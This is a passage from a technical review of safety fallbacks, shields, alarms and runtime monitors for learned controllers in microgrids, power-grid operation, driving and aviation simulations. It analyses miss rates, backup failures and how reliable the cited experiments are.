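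Control returned to the neural controller after each of these failovers. The droop controller ran for an average of 7 or 8 steps with m = 2 and 16 to 19 steps with m = 4, so the longest average was about 61 milliseconds.

### Why a coarse simulation cannot see the switch

Many studies of a whole region advance in steps of a second or more, and one second contains 312 control periods. In the dummy-controller test, the time from the start of the run to the point where the limit would have been crossed was about 0.42 seconds. A simulation with one-second steps would record the voltage only before and after this episode. In the attack experiments it would also miss the return to the learned controller, so the inverter would seem to have been under that controller all along.

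Such a simulation has to assume the outcome of the switch. The modeler can base that assumption on separate runs of a single inverter in 3.2-millisecond steps, from many starting states and with several kinds of fault. Each run records whether the voltage stayed within its limits, how long the droop controller was in charge, and how much the inverter's power output changed during that time. The regional model then draws from these records whenever an inverter faces a demand. This preserves the variation between cases, which a single failure probability would lose.

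The records are valid only for the conditions covered by the fast runs. A cascade is likely to produce conditions outside those runs, such as a deep voltage dip at the inverter. When that happens, the regional model should flag the case or start a new fast run.

Shortening the time step helps only if the step becomes very short. With steps of 100 milliseconds, the switch to the droop controller and the return would still usually fall within one step, as would the whole safety margin with steps of 10 milliseconds. The simulation needs a time step of about the control period to reproduce the decision to switch.

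### Retraining while the backup is in control

In the traditional Simplex design, as Phan and colleagues describe it, the switch to the backup controller is permanent. They wanted the learned controller to resume control later, which makes little sense if it will repeat the same mistake, so they added a component that retrains the network while the backup runs the plant.

Meanwhile, the network runs in what Phan and colleagues call shadow mode. At each step it receives the current state and computes an action, but the real plant follows the backup instead. A one-step simulation calculates where the network's action would have led, and the training algorithm rewards the network for good performance or penalizes it if the action would have triggered a failover. The researchers also keep the samples from the original training and replace them only gradually, which made the network's behavior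 change more smoothly.

They offer two return rules of their own. The first simulates the network and the plant together for a number of steps and returns control if no failover would occur. The second returns control once the plant is far enough from the states in which the network would trigger a failover. Unlike the rule for the microgrid, both take account of what the network would do, but the first requires repeated simulation during operation.

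A training experiment in the same paper is relevant to estimating how often a learned controller will need its backup. Phan and colleagues trained controllers for an inverted pendulum, a pole that falls over unless the controller balances it. In one version, whenever the learner proposed an unrecoverable action, the backup's action replaced it and the training algorithm learned from the replacement. In the other, the algorithm kept the unrecoverable action as a training sample with a large penalty and ended the attempt safely. After a million training steps, they tested the controllers from 1,000 starting states. The controllers trained with replacements produced unrecoverable actions in every test, while those trained with penalties never did.

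The pendulum is a toy problem, and the gap may be smaller elsewhere. But it is plausible that a controller never exposed to the consequences of its bad actions in training would not learn to avoid them. Two controllers with the same architecture and the same backup could then differ enormously in how often they fail over, so a modeler would have to know how each was trained.

Damare and colleagues applied online retraining to the inverter's network, using the attacks from their earlier experiment to trigger it. They compared shadow mode with a method that takes less computation, learning from the droop controller's own actions without simulation, and found that the two helped about equally. After the network had retrained on each attack in turn, they repeated the attacks. Some still succeeded in each configuration with m = 2, but none did with m = 3 or m = 4.

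The likely reason is the amount of training data. In the first configuration, the droop controller was in charge for a total of 56 steps with m = 2 and 128 with m = 4, and each step supplied a training sample. The return rule thus affects later failovers as well as the current one. But the network had just retrained on these same attacks, so the result does not show that it would resist new ones.

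Retraining also complicates the reliability estimate. The usual formulas assume a constant demand rate, which does not fit an inverter that changes after every failover. Inverters that leave the factory with identical networks will also slowly diverge if each retrains on its own. This might make a common-cause failover somewhat less likely over time, but nobody in this project tested that.

### Where the guarantee could fail

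The proof assumes an exact model of the plant. Damare and colleagues derived the certificate from a MATLAB model and checked that model against the more detailed one in RTDS by comparing 100 runs under the droop controller. The two models' voltages differed by an average of 0.2 volts with the panels alone and 1.0 volt with all three sources, where the largest difference was 1.4 volts. One cause is that the MATLAB model ignores the dynamics of the transmission lines.

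These errors are small in absolute terms, but so was the voltage margin at the moment of switching, 2.3 volts, which Damare and colleagues measured only in the simplest configuration. The two figures are not directly comparable, since one describes whole runs and the other a single prediction step. Still, the 2022 rule does not allow for errors in the model, because λ(u) covers only the omitted part of the Taylor series.

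*A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (Damare, Roy and colleagues, 2022, last revised November 2024) extends the method to plants for which the engineer has only an approximate model with a bound on its error. It also covers hybrid plants, whose dynamics change from mode to mode. In the earlier 2022 experiments, the battery had to stay in one mode for the whole run, whereas a real battery alternates between charging and discharging. Inverters also have modes. When a protective current limiter engages, the voltage controller no longer determines the output.

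The new experiments use a complex model of a real microgrid. The fallback kept the microgrid safe under attacks on the neural controller, even though it had only approximate dynamics to work with. The journal version of the same title (2025) reports that the switches still came only a few control periods before a violation would have occurred, so the allowance for model error did not make the rule much more cautious. All of these results come from simulation, and the guarantee holds only while the model error stays within the assumed bound. An engineer can measure that bound in ordinary operation, but the error may exceed it when the grid is damaged.

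The second assumption is that the decision module receives the true state. Phan and colleagues explicitly assume that both controllers have access to the full state, and they add that reconstructing a partly hidden state from past measurements is error-prone. In the microgrid, a voltage sensor that reads 2.3 volts low, an error of less than half a percent, would delay the switch until the voltage was at about the limit. The attack experiments do not cover this case either, because they alter only the network's input and leave the decision module with correct measurements. An attacker who altered the shared sensor would give both the network and the decision module wrong measurements.

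The plant must also start in a recoverable state. A short circuit on a nearby line can push it out of the recoverable region in a few milliseconds without any controller making a mistake. The decision module would then reasonably call the droop controller, but the certificate would no longer guarantee that the voltage stays within its limits. A simulation should record this case separately from missed detections, since a better detector would not prevent it.

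The last assumption is that the rest of the microgrid does not change. In the droop equations, the power an inverter delivers depends on the voltages and phase angles of its neighbors and on the lines between them. The certificate holds for only one set of neighbors, so each configuration needed its own. Damare and colleagues disconnected the diesel generator in the middle of a run, and in another experiment the battery as well. The neural controller kept the voltage in its narrow band both times, with lasting drops of 0.11 and 0.13 percent. These results are encouraging evidence about the neural controller, but they do not test the guarantee, because the voltage stayed so close to the reference that the fallback was not needed.

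The equations also do not contain the loads explicitly. Damare and colleagues represented changes in demand by varying the planned power of the inverters, which is a reasonable shortcut in ordinary operation. But if several neighboring inverters switch to their droop controllers within the same few milliseconds, the surroundings change in a way that no single inverter's certificate covers, and it is an open question whether the separate guarantees still combine.

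## Reinforcement-learned grid operators with a shield or an alarm

The droop controller made a good backup because Damare and colleagues could certify the states from which it keeps the voltage safe. Experiments with learned control of a whole transmission grid have no such certificate. The agent does the job of control-room operators and decides every few minutes which lines to switch and which power stations to turn up or down. If it gets into trouble, a shield can block its action or an alarm can call a person.

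### A grid that the agent has to keep running

Most of this research uses Grid2Op, an open-source platform from the French transmission company RTE for modeling sequential decisions on a power grid. At each step, usually five minutes of simulated time, an agent observes the flows, demand and generation, and chooses an action. It can disconnect or reconnect a line, regroup the connections inside a substation, or redispatch generation, which means moving power stations away from their planned output. A power-flow program then calculates the next state. The key measure is each line's loading, which is its current divided by its thermal limit.

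Overloads can start a cascade. In *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues, 2026), the simulated protection disconnects a line after more than three consecutive steps above its limit, or at once if its load exceeds twice that limit. The power then takes other routes and can overload other lines. In *Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021), an episode ended as soon as any substation lost some of its supply. An experiment that stops there shows when a collapse starts but not how large it becomes. It also leaves out switching transients, because the power-flow program calculates only steady states, and one five-minute step covers about 94,000 control periods of the solar inverter.

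Successful agents do nothing most of the time. *Learning to Run Power Networks* (2026) traces this to a 2019 entry in the L2RPN ("Learning to Run a Power Network") competitions, which acted only when line loading passed a warning threshold. All later solutions used some version of this rule. The 2021 winner acted about 24 times in a simulated week of 2,016 steps. Doing nothing makes sense when the grid is lightly loaded, but a fallback has to work when the grid is in trouble.

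### Restricting the choices or correcting the action

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes two places for a shield. A preemptive shield gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from. A post-posed shield replaces the agent's chosen action only if it is unsafe, so engineers can add this shield to a finished policy without changing the agent.

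If a post-posed shield is active during training, the designer has to decide how to reward an action that the shield replaced. The training algorithm can penalize the unsafe proposal or give it the reward that the replacement earned. The second option does not discourage the agent from proposing unsafe actions, which is consistent with the pendulum experiment of Phan and colleagues. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (2023) found that, in several small control problems, agents trained with a shield outperformed agents that received one only after training. A policy trained without a shield may depend on a strategy that the shield forbids.

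Alshiekh and colleagues treat control as a game against the environment. The *winning region* contains every state from which the controller can avoid unsafe states forever, whatever the environment does. It resembles the recoverable region but does not depend on a particular backup.

Their example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 liters and must neither overflow nor run dry. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 liters a second, up to 1 liter a second flows out, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. The shield forbids opening the valve above 93 liters, because three seconds of full inflow with no outflow would add 6 liters. It also forbids closing the valve below 4 liters, because up to 3 liters could drain before the valve can open again. A shield that checked only the next second would permit opening the valve at 97 liters, and the tank could overflow during the second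 after that.

The replacement action must also lead to a state in the winning region. Every state in the region has at least one such action, so the shield always has a safe choice. The guarantee requires a simplified model that allows for everything the real environment can do.

### A shield with one step of lookahead

*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (Malik, 2026), an April preprint, tests a post-posed shield in Grid2Op. According to its appendix, the agent can do nothing or disconnect a single line, and the shield simulates the proposed action one step ahead. If any line would exceed 0.98 of its limit, the shield replaces the action with doing nothing. The main text describes a threshold of 1.0 and a substitute that is the nearest safe action from a small precomputed set. Malik does not explain the difference. The discussion here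 follows the appendix, which is more specific.

Malik trained the policies on a standard 14-node test grid. The stress test forced a line outage on that grid, and results were averaged over 20 episodes of at most 200 steps each. In another test, the policies ran on a larger grid without retraining, and a stricter filter replaced the plain shield.

| Grid | Controller | Steps survived | Peak loading | Vetoes per episode |
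|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 nodes, forced outage | unshielded policy | 50.35 | 1.21 | 0 |
| 14 nodes, forced outage | shielded policy | 158.0 | 1.14 | 23.6 |
| 14 nodes, forced outage | hierarchical policy with shield | 200.0 | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| Larger grid | unshielded policy | 200.0 | 0.88 | 0 |
| Larger grid | filter only | 200.0 | 0.91 | 18.8 |
| Larger grid | hierarchical policy, no filter | 200.0 | 0.98 | 0 |
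| Larger grid | hierarchical policy with filter | 200.0 | 0.87 | 12.4 |

In the outage test, the shield roughly tripled the time the grid survived. However, the average peak loading was 1.14, above the 0.98 limit the shield was supposed to enforce on every line.

One likely reason is that doing nothing is not a verified backup. The rule tests the agent's proposed action but not the inaction that replaces it. Suppose, using invented loadings, that an outage has pushed a line to 1.20 of its limit and the agent proposes an action that would bring it down to 1.03. The shield vetoes the action because 1.03 is above 0.98, and the line stays at 1.20. A second action might have brought the line under its limit before the protection disconnected it, but the shield blocks any two-step rescue whose first step fails the test. A better rule would compare each action with doing nothing.

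The one-step lookahead can also miss delayed overloads. A disconnection can leave every line below 0.98 five minutes later but too little capacity for the evening peak. Malik's list of actions contains no reconnection, so the agent could not undo the disconnection. The tank has the same problem, because the dangerous decision comes several steps before the overflow. Malik names this limitation and suggests simulating further ahead.

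### What doing nothing and looking further ahead are worth

Krame Kadurha and colleagues tested doing nothing as a strategy of its own in 764 simulated weeks on a 118-node grid, where an opponent disconnected lines without warning. The grid survived the week in 152 cases, or 20 percent, compared with 706 under their full controller. Malik's shield does nothing for only one step at a time, so these figures are not the failure rate of that substitute. But if a policy proposes one unsafe action after another, the shield keeps doing nothing until the unsafe proposals stop.

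If no candidate action improves on doing nothing, their controller does nothing only when the forecast peak loading stays below 1.20. At 1.20 or above, it tries other fallbacks until it finds one that lets the simulated grid survive the next two steps.

A separate safeguard looks eight steps (40 minutes) ahead and overrides the chosen action only if it finds another that keeps the grid running longer than both the chosen action and doing nothing. The controller completed 706 weeks with the safeguard and 688 without it. The safeguard did harm in some weeks, since the controller completed 34 weeks only with it and 16 only without it. More lookahead helps, but less than one might expect, perhaps because none of these simulations include unannounced outages.

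The experiments also show that a program that performs poorly on its own can be valuable when its proposals are checked. An optimization program for redispatch completed only 70 weeks alone. The full controller simulates the program's proposals before using them, and the program was its most valuable component. Removing it cut the number of completed weeks to 631.

Some of the 706 completions depend on a quirk of the benchmark. The simulated opponent cancels its attack on a region if one of the lines it could attack there is already out of service. Krame Kadurha and colleagues report that they exploited this by deliberately keeping one such line disconnected in each region. Without this tactic, attacks rose from 62 to 2,378 and completions fell to 679. A real storm can still damage a region where a line is already out, so a modeler should exclude this part of the gain.

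### How much Malik's results can support

The shielded hierarchical policy had the best result in the outage test, but this is weak evidence about the shield, which issued only five vetoes in all 20 episodes (0.25 per episode), compared with 472 for the shielded flat policy. The result is probably due mostly to the hierarchical policy itself, though the test did not include that policy without its shield. It is also unclear what makes the policy hierarchical, because Malik describes the two layers as the policy and the shield itself.

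A policy that mostly does nothing would also receive few vetoes. Malik gives no result for a policy that always does nothing, so readers cannot tell whether the hierarchical policy learned to operate the grid or just to avoid acting.

Every controller, including the unshielded policy, lasted all 200 steps on the larger grid, which contradicts Malik's claim that unshielded policies also fail there. The filter alone issued 18.8 vetoes per episode, and peak loading was slightly higher than without it. This comparison may not isolate the filter's effect, since some passages in the preprint describe this variant as a filter on random actions.

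The cap of 200 steps, less than 17 hours, is also short. *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* (2025) tested an agent on the 14-node grid for 35 episodes of up to 8,064 steps, or four weeks. Malik's larger grid comes from the 2021 competition, in which a scenario lasted 2,016 steps. The winning agent completed 16 of 24 scenarios, but five of its eight failures came after step 200, so it would have completed 21 with Malik's cap.

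Malik is the only author, reports no spread between episodes, and left a drafting note in the text about inserting the charts. A shield plausibly helps an agent that would otherwise disconnect one line too many, but the size of the effect is too uncertain to use as a parameter in another simulation.

### An alarm and a limited attention budget

In 2021 Marot and colleagues organized "Learning to Run a Power Network with Trust", a competition with 100 participants in which the fallback was a human operator. An agent operated the grid and could also send an alarm that named one of three zones. No human took over in the simulation, and the alarm affected only the score. The competition therefore measured whether an operator would have received a useful warning, not whether the operator could have saved the grid.

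Marot and colleagues represented the operator's attention as a budget. Each alarm uses one unit, and the budget otherwise grows by 1.5 units a day up to a maximum of three. An agent that has used its whole budget has to wait 16 hours before it can send another alarm.

Operating cost made up 70 percent of the final score and alarms 30 percent. Each scenario earned an alarm score as follows:

- 100 points if the grid survived the week.
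- Up to 100 points if it collapsed after a valid alarm.
- −200 points if it collapsed without one.

An alarm was valid if it came between 10 and 60 minutes before the collapse. The best time was 35 minutes, which would let an operator study the problem and make an informed decision. With T for the warning time in minutes, the published formula for a valid alarm is

100 × (1 − |T − 35|/25) × F,

where F is 1 if the alarm named the right zone and 0.67 if it did not. The published results do not fit this formula. For example, two alarms 45 minutes before a collapse scored 56, although the formula allows only 60 or about 40. All nine scores for valid alarms fit

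100 × (1 − ((T − 35)/25)²) × F

with F equal to 1 or two thirds, so a modeler who wants to reproduce the competition should use the squared version.

The two best agents each kept the grid running in 16 of the 24 scenarios. The winner sent a valid alarm in five of its eight failures and the runner-up in four of eight. Eight failures are too few to rank the two agents, since the 95 percent confidence interval for five out of eight is about 24 to 91 percent. The fitted formula also shows that only one of the nine valid alarms named the right zone.

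In the other seven failures, the alarm came at the wrong time. Six alarms came only ten minutes before the collapse, often just after the opponent had disconnected an important high-voltage line. The seventh came 75 minutes before, and the runner-up had no alarm budget left when it needed another. An alarm is useful for problems that build up slowly, but it can do little about a sudden outage that collapses the grid within minutes.

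The winner gave timely warning of five failures, but it sent roughly 80 alarms over all scenarios to do so, or about 0.63 a day. Most of the other alarms preceded trouble that the agent then handled by itself.

The winning agent used a neural network to predict the effects of its actions and searched for sequences of up to four actions that would relieve an overload. It sent an alarm only if it found none (van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai, 2025, *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning*). The runner-up relied more on simple rules and reacted quickly to any overload, so it ran short of attention more often. It also had a trained model that estimated how appropriate an alarm would be, with a threshold of 70 percent.

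### A better controller is harder to monitor

Marot and colleagues then tried two rule-based alarms on two other agents, one that did nothing and one that used simulation to choose corrective actions. Neither agent completed any of the 24 test scenarios, so the alarms had 24 failures to predict for each agent.

The simple alarm went off when one line was out of service and another was overloaded. It gave a valid warning in 14 scenarios for the agent that did nothing, but in only 10 for the active agent. A more elaborate alarm also simulated the loss of each line the opponent might attack, which raised these counts to 21 and 13.

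With the same elaborate alarm, the miss rate was 3 in 24 for one agent and 11 in 24 for the other. Without corrective action, an overload during an outage almost always ends in collapse, so the collapse is easy to predict. The active agent solves some of these problems, so alarms about them waste attention, and its remaining failures have more complicated causes.

A miss rate therefore depends on both the detector and the controller. Unlike a Simplex safety proof, it may change when engineers retrain the controller, so they would have to measure it again after each retraining.

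### Alarms since 2021

Grid2Op still includes the alarm and a training reward for it, with an attention budget and a bonus for identifying the right zone. Its code for a later "alert" feature rewards agents for reporting potential line overloads.

AI4REALNET, a European research project running from October 2023 to March 2027, is working on predicting when an agent will fail. In *AINETUS*, a February presentation, Bessa (2026) lists failure prediction and uncertainty estimates among the alarm functions of the project's open-source software. The project planned to integrate the components at RTE in April 2026. LF Energy's *AINETUS* page places the software at the "sandbox" stage and lists smart alarm management as a future use. Neither source gives a miss rate for the failure predictor.

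In real control rooms, AI so far has little control to hand over. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) describes AI decision support for transmission operators as still in its infancy. Its example tool, GridOptions, only makes suggestions, and the human operator keeps full control. The alarm competition therefore modeled more autonomy than GridOptions has.

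AI4REALNET's *AI Competitions* notice announced three open competitions for 2026, on power grids, railways and air traffic. In the power grid competition, which Krame Kadurha and colleagues entered, operating cost counted for 80 percent of the score and renewable energy use for 20 percent. Alarms no longer counted, so the scoring did not reward agents for giving a warning before they failed.

Krame Kadurha and colleagues' controller completed 189 of the 208 final test scenarios without a learned decision rule. They had also tried learned components but detected no improvement. In one attempt relevant to alarms, they trained classifiers to predict whether the grid would survive an outage over the next 40 to 200 steps, and used them to rank possible actions. The rankings scored between 0.57 and 0.61 on a measure where random ranking scores 0.5. This suggests that collapses are hard to foresee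 several hours ahead, although ranking actions is not the same as predicting an agent's failure.

### What to record in each run

A simulation with a shield should log the forecasts for the proposed action and its substitute, and how far ahead each forecast looks. This distinguishes vetoes that prevented a collapse from those that replaced one bad action with another. It also identifies cases where every available action was unsafe, so a better shield would not have helped. Krame Kadurha and colleagues already calculate a suitable quantity, the number of steps the simulated grid survives after each action. The log should also include what the forecasts leave out, especially unannounced outages. The forecasts are fast enough for this time scale, since 99 percent of the Krame Kadurha controller's decisions took less than 0.77 seconds.

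A veto count is hard to interpret without knowing when the vetoes occurred. Twenty in a row after an outage mean the fallback was effectively running the grid, while twenty scattered over a week may be harmless. The log should include how often the agent itself chose to do nothing, because a low veto count can come from a good policy or from one that rarely acts.

For an alarm, the most useful entry is the time from the warning to the collapse. The competition reduced it to valid or invalid, but the published warning times allow a finer calculation. The two best agents had 16 failures between them, 14 of them in the seven scenarios that both agents failed. The number with enough warning depends on how long the operator needs:

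| Time the operator needs | Failures with enough warning, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 16 |
| 15 minutes | 10 |
| 20 minutes | 9 |
| 35 minutes | 7 |
| 45 minutes | 3 |

The same alarms would therefore be excellent for an operator who can act within ten minutes and poor for one who needs half an hour. A simulation that draws from the recorded times can vary the assumed response time, which a fixed miss rate would hide.

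In these experiments, one agent controls the whole grid. *MARL2Grid-TR*, a benchmark developed with transmission system operators, instead allows separate agents to control substations and generators. If several such agents share one human operator, their alarms draw on the same attention budget, and the response time for each alarm includes any wait while the operator deals with the others.

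## Monitors that miss, and backups called too late

The alarm competition covered only the warning. A driving experiment from June 2026 also included the backup, and most of the remaining failures happened after the backup had taken over.

In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, Tsai and Hariri (2026) simulated a car that had to pass checkpoints, stay out of restricted zones and reach its goal within its fuel budget. They injected faults into the high-level commands, so the planner might skip a checkpoint or choose too long a route. The planner was rule-based, and the main experiment had no learned controller. The results are still useful evidence about monitors and backups, which work the same way whatever produces the bad command.

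The monitor simulated each command several steps ahead. If the car would become unsafe or could no longer complete its mission, the monitor rejected the command, and the backup kept the car in its lane and slowed it down. Tsai and Hariri ran each method 108 times, with three checkpoint layouts. The car completed 44 percent of its missions without a monitor and 73 percent with this one. A conventional Simplex monitor, which checked only for dangers such as collisions, detected none of the mission faults and left the success rate at 44 percent.

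Tsai and Hariri then classified the failures that remained:

| Category | Failed runs, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Fallback activated but insufficient | 30 |
| Driving-safety failure | 24 |
| Dense traffic | 21 |
| Persistent fault | 18 |
| Difficult checkpoint layout | 18 |
| Fault that partly cleared | 12 |
| No detection of the mission fault, or late detection | 9 |
| Restricted-zone violation | 6 |

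Thirty failures in 108 runs would be a success rate of 72 percent, while the headline figure of 73 percent implies 29 failures. The one-run discrepancy makes little difference, and it may arise because the table describes the version of the monitor that looked four steps ahead, for which Tsai and Hariri report 72 percent.

The overlap between categories matters more. The fallback was active in all 30 failed runs, including the nine with no or late detection. In those nine, the backup may have started too late or in response to a different danger. Tsai and Hariri conclude that the failures mainly reflect a weak backup, but only 21 of the 30, though still a large majority, clearly support this. The 24 driving-safety failures are also striking, because a backup that keeps to its lane and slows down should be good at avoiding them.

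### Misses and backup failures in one formula

The formula p = m + (1 − m)b gives the chance of losing a unit once its learned controller is about to act unsafely. To get the chance of a loss in ordinary operation, let q be the probability that the controller makes a dangerous error during some fixed period, such as one trip or one day. Then

probability of failure = q[m + (1 − m)b],

where m, the miss rate, includes warnings that come too late, and b is still the chance that the backup fails even when called in time.

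The driving experiment allows a rough estimate of m and b. About 60 of the 108 runs failed without a monitor. Suppose the same 60 runs were in danger with the monitor, and that 30 of them failed, nine because of detection and 21 because of the backup. Then m is 9/60, or 0.15, and b is 21/51, or about 0.41, so the bracketed term is 0.50. Perfect detection would lower it only to 0.41, while a perfect backup would lower it to 0.15. The estimate ignores any failures the monitor caused, but the difference is large enough to suggest that effort should go into improving the backup.

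The same thing happens with a much better backup:

| Miss rate m | Backup failure b | m + (1 − m)b |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.145 |
| 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.0595 |
| 0.10 | 0.005 | 0.1045 |
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.015 |

With b at 0.05, a detector that misses a tenth as often reduces failures only by a factor of about 2.4. No detector can bring the bracketed term below 0.05.

*Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) proposes judging monitors by their effect on the whole system. Its "safety gain" compares the system with and without the monitor, and its "residual hazard" compares the monitored system with an ideal one. Neither can be calculated from a detection score alone. If all failures are equally harmful and the ideal system never fails, the safety gain is q(1 − m)(1 − b) and the residual hazard is the failure probability above.

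### Misses among the controller's errors

In the formula, m is the share of the controller's dangerous errors that the detector lets through. Benchmarks for out-of-distribution detectors usually measure a different miss rate. They mix familiar and unfamiliar inputs and count how many unfamiliar ones the detector lets through. It is easy to use that rate as m by mistake, but it doesn't cover errors on familiar inputs, where many of the dangerous ones may occur.

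Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, use a traffic sign detector for European roads to illustrate three problems. A Chinese sign lies outside the conditions engineers designed the system for. A rare European sign lies within them, but the training data contain too few examples. The network may also fail to learn a sign because of how its designers set up the training. A monitor that flags unusual images is unlikely to catch this third problem.

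In an invented example, a controller makes 100 dangerous errors, 40 on unfamiliar inputs and 60 on familiar ones. A detector flags 95 percent of unfamiliar inputs and 5 percent of familiar ones, and the same rates hold for the inputs that lead to errors. It misses 2 of the 40 errors and 57 of the 60, so m is 59 percent, although the detector's benchmark miss rate is 5 percent. The benchmark can also make a detector look worse than it is, if the controller handles mildly unfamiliar inputs and fails only on extreme ones, which are easy to detect.

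Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues (2025) started from the network's errors in *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance*. They simulated a platoon, a line of automated vehicles following a human-driven one. A neural network reads traffic signs to determine the speed limit. A monitoring method called SafeML compares the color values of each image with those of the training images for the sign the network predicts. If the difference is statistically significant, SafeML flags the image as unreliable.

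The flag goes into a Bayesian network, a model that combines uncertain evidence into probabilities. Its other inputs are the vehicle's speed, its distance from the next vehicle and the quality of its sensors, and its output is a probability for each of six system states. The most serious state requires a fallback to a simpler form of cruise control. For a vehicle driving at 40 kilometers per hour, below the speed limit read from the image, this state had a probability of 54 percent if SafeML flagged the image and 4 percent if it did not. When SafeML misses an error, the other inputs therefore do little to raise the probability of a fallback.

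Arshadizadeh and colleagues mention occasional misses but give no rate, and they show too few examples to estimate one. SafeML flagged eight of ten test images, and the network had misread six of those eight. The table lists the two unflagged images as correctly read, but the text describes one of them as misread, so SafeML missed either none of six errors or one of seven. Even if the images were a random sample and SafeML missed one of seven, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true miss rate would run from below 1 percent to 58 percent.

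### A hundred chances to notice the same error

A monitor usually checks many times while an error lasts, and a simulation that treats the checks as independent can greatly underestimate the chance that they all miss. Suppose that each of 100 checks misses with probability one half. The chance that all 100 miss is less than one in a million trillion trillion if the checks are independent, but one half if whatever causes the first miss also causes the rest.

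Persistent misses are usually more plausible. One of the misread traffic signs in the platooning study was dark and low in contrast, and it would have looked much the same a tenth of a second later. A monitor that missed it once would probably have missed it again.

A simple model can represent both cases. Let s be the share of errors that the monitor can never see, and let u be the chance that a single check misses one of the others. After n checks, the miss rate is

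s + (1 − s)uⁿ.

With s = 0.2 and u = 0.375, one check misses half of all errors and five checks miss about 21 percent. Another 95 checks bring this down only to 20 percent.

The simulation should decide once, at the start of each error, whether the monitor can detect it. To estimate s, an engineer has to count the errors that no check caught, because the share of individual checks that missed would be the same in both extreme cases above. If many units use the same monitor under the same conditions, one random draw may have to apply to all of them, which affects the size of a cascade.

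### Correct warnings that come too late

The usual detection scores also don't measure delay. *Quantitative Predictive Monitoring and Control for Safe Human-Machine Interaction* (2024) compares two monitors for an artificial pancreas, a device that measures blood sugar and doses insulin. Both use the same neural network to forecast blood sugar, but one checks only the average forecast, while the other also accounts for the forecast's uncertainty.

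For high blood sugar in adults, the two monitors had similar F1 scores, 0.56 and 0.63, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalizes both misses and false alarms. But the first gave an average warning of 1.9 minutes and the second 22.2 minutes. If a correction takes ten minutes to work, the first monitor is nearly useless. The second may be good enough, although the average does not show how many of its warnings came less than ten minutes ahead.

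The driving experiment has an even clearer example. Tsai and Hariri varied how many steps ahead their monitor looked:

| Steps ahead | Faults detected | Missions completed | Fallbacks per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 52% | 16.8 |
| 2 | 94% | 54% | 15.4 |
| 4 | 86% | 72% | 5.2 |
| 6 | 78% | 73% | 5.5 |
| 8 | 75% | 73% | 5.5 |

The car completed the fewest missions with the monitor that had the highest detection rate, so an engineer choosing by detection rate would have picked the worst monitor. Tsai and Hariri explain that monitors with short horizons react too late. A monitor that looks one step ahead probably lets the car get into trouble and then detects that trouble repeatedly.

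A simulation can avoid this mistake by tracking two times for each error. Let D be the delay from the start of the error until the backup acts, and W the time during which the backup could still save the plant. The backup comes too late if D ≥ W. Suppose W is exponentially distributed with a mean of ten minutes. A one-minute delay is then too long in about 10 percent of cases, and a five-minute delay in 39 percent.

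W depends on the state of the plant, so the same detector can perform worse during an emergency. In Krame Kadurha and colleagues' grid simulation, the protection immediately disconnects any line whose load exceeds twice its limit, so a warning after that point cannot save the line. A fixed miss rate measured on a lightly loaded grid would not account for this.

### Calibrating a monitor on recorded faults

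Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023), in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, try to control both m and b. Their system uses model predictive control (MPC), which plans a short time ahead, carries out the first action, then plans again. At each step, it plans one maneuver for the task and another that would bring the vehicle to safety without the neural network. Both begin with the same action, so the second is still available if the network fails a moment later.

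In one simulation, a drone has to cross a road and may land on either side but not on the road. It slows down before crossing until it can plan a safe landing on the far side. A drone that planned its landing only after its vision had failed came down on the road. In the formula, planning ahead makes b zero as long as the model and its error limits hold and the backup is called in time. The drone simulations assumed a perfect monitor, so they tested only the advance planning.

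Sinha and colleagues simulated an aircraft taxiing along a runway. A neural network estimated the aircraft's position from camera images. They trained it on 40,000 images from clear mornings, then ran it at other times of day and in rain and snow. A second network, the monitor, produced an anomaly score that rises when an image looks unlike the training data. The fallback was to brake to a stop.

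The score alone does not determine when to brake. Sinha and colleagues chose the threshold by *conformal prediction*, a statistical method that compares a new case with recorded ones:

1. They ran the aircraft 100 times with a supervisor that knew its true position and braked as soon as the network's estimate was off by more than a set amount.
2. From each run with such a fault, they kept the anomaly score at the moment when the fault began.
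3. In later runs, the monitor compared each new score with the recorded ones. It triggered the fallback unless the new score was lower than nearly all of them.

For example, a monitor might trigger whenever the anomaly score is at least as high as the lowest score among 19 recorded faults. It misses a new fault only if that fault scores lower than all 19. If the new fault comes from the same source as the recorded ones, each of the 20 scores is equally likely to be the lowest, so the chance of a miss is one in twenty. The miss rate is the same however good the anomaly score is, but a poor score causes many more false alarms.

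For n recorded faults and a chosen risk level δ, the general result is

miss rate ≤ δ + 1/(n + 1) + TV.

The first two terms limit the chance of a miss, although a sentence below the published result describes them as the chance of a timely warning. TV, the total variation distance, measures how much the faults in operation differ from the recorded ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. It is zero if conditions stay the same and the recorded runs used the same controller. Otherwise, it can make the guarantee worthless, and Sinha and colleagues note that nobody can bound it tightly without further assumptions.

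The calibration also handles repeated checks. It covers the moment when the first fault of a run begins, so it needs no assumption about how later checks relate to each other. The drawback is that the fallback latches, meaning it stays on once triggered.

In 900 test runs, the miss rate stayed below the bound at every risk level. Bounds as low as 5 percent produced almost no false alarms. With a bound of 10 percent, no aircraft left the runway, and more than 80 percent of the aircraft that the fallback stopped would otherwise have failed. The test runs used the same mix of weather as the calibration runs, so the results confirm the method under its own assumptions but do not test it in new conditions.

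The bound is also an average over all the sets of faults an engineer might have recorded. With 19 faults, the average miss rate is 5 percent, but about 14 percent of possible sets would produce a threshold with a true miss rate above 10 percent. A careful modeler would vary m between simulations to reflect this variation.

### What zero misses in 300 trials supports

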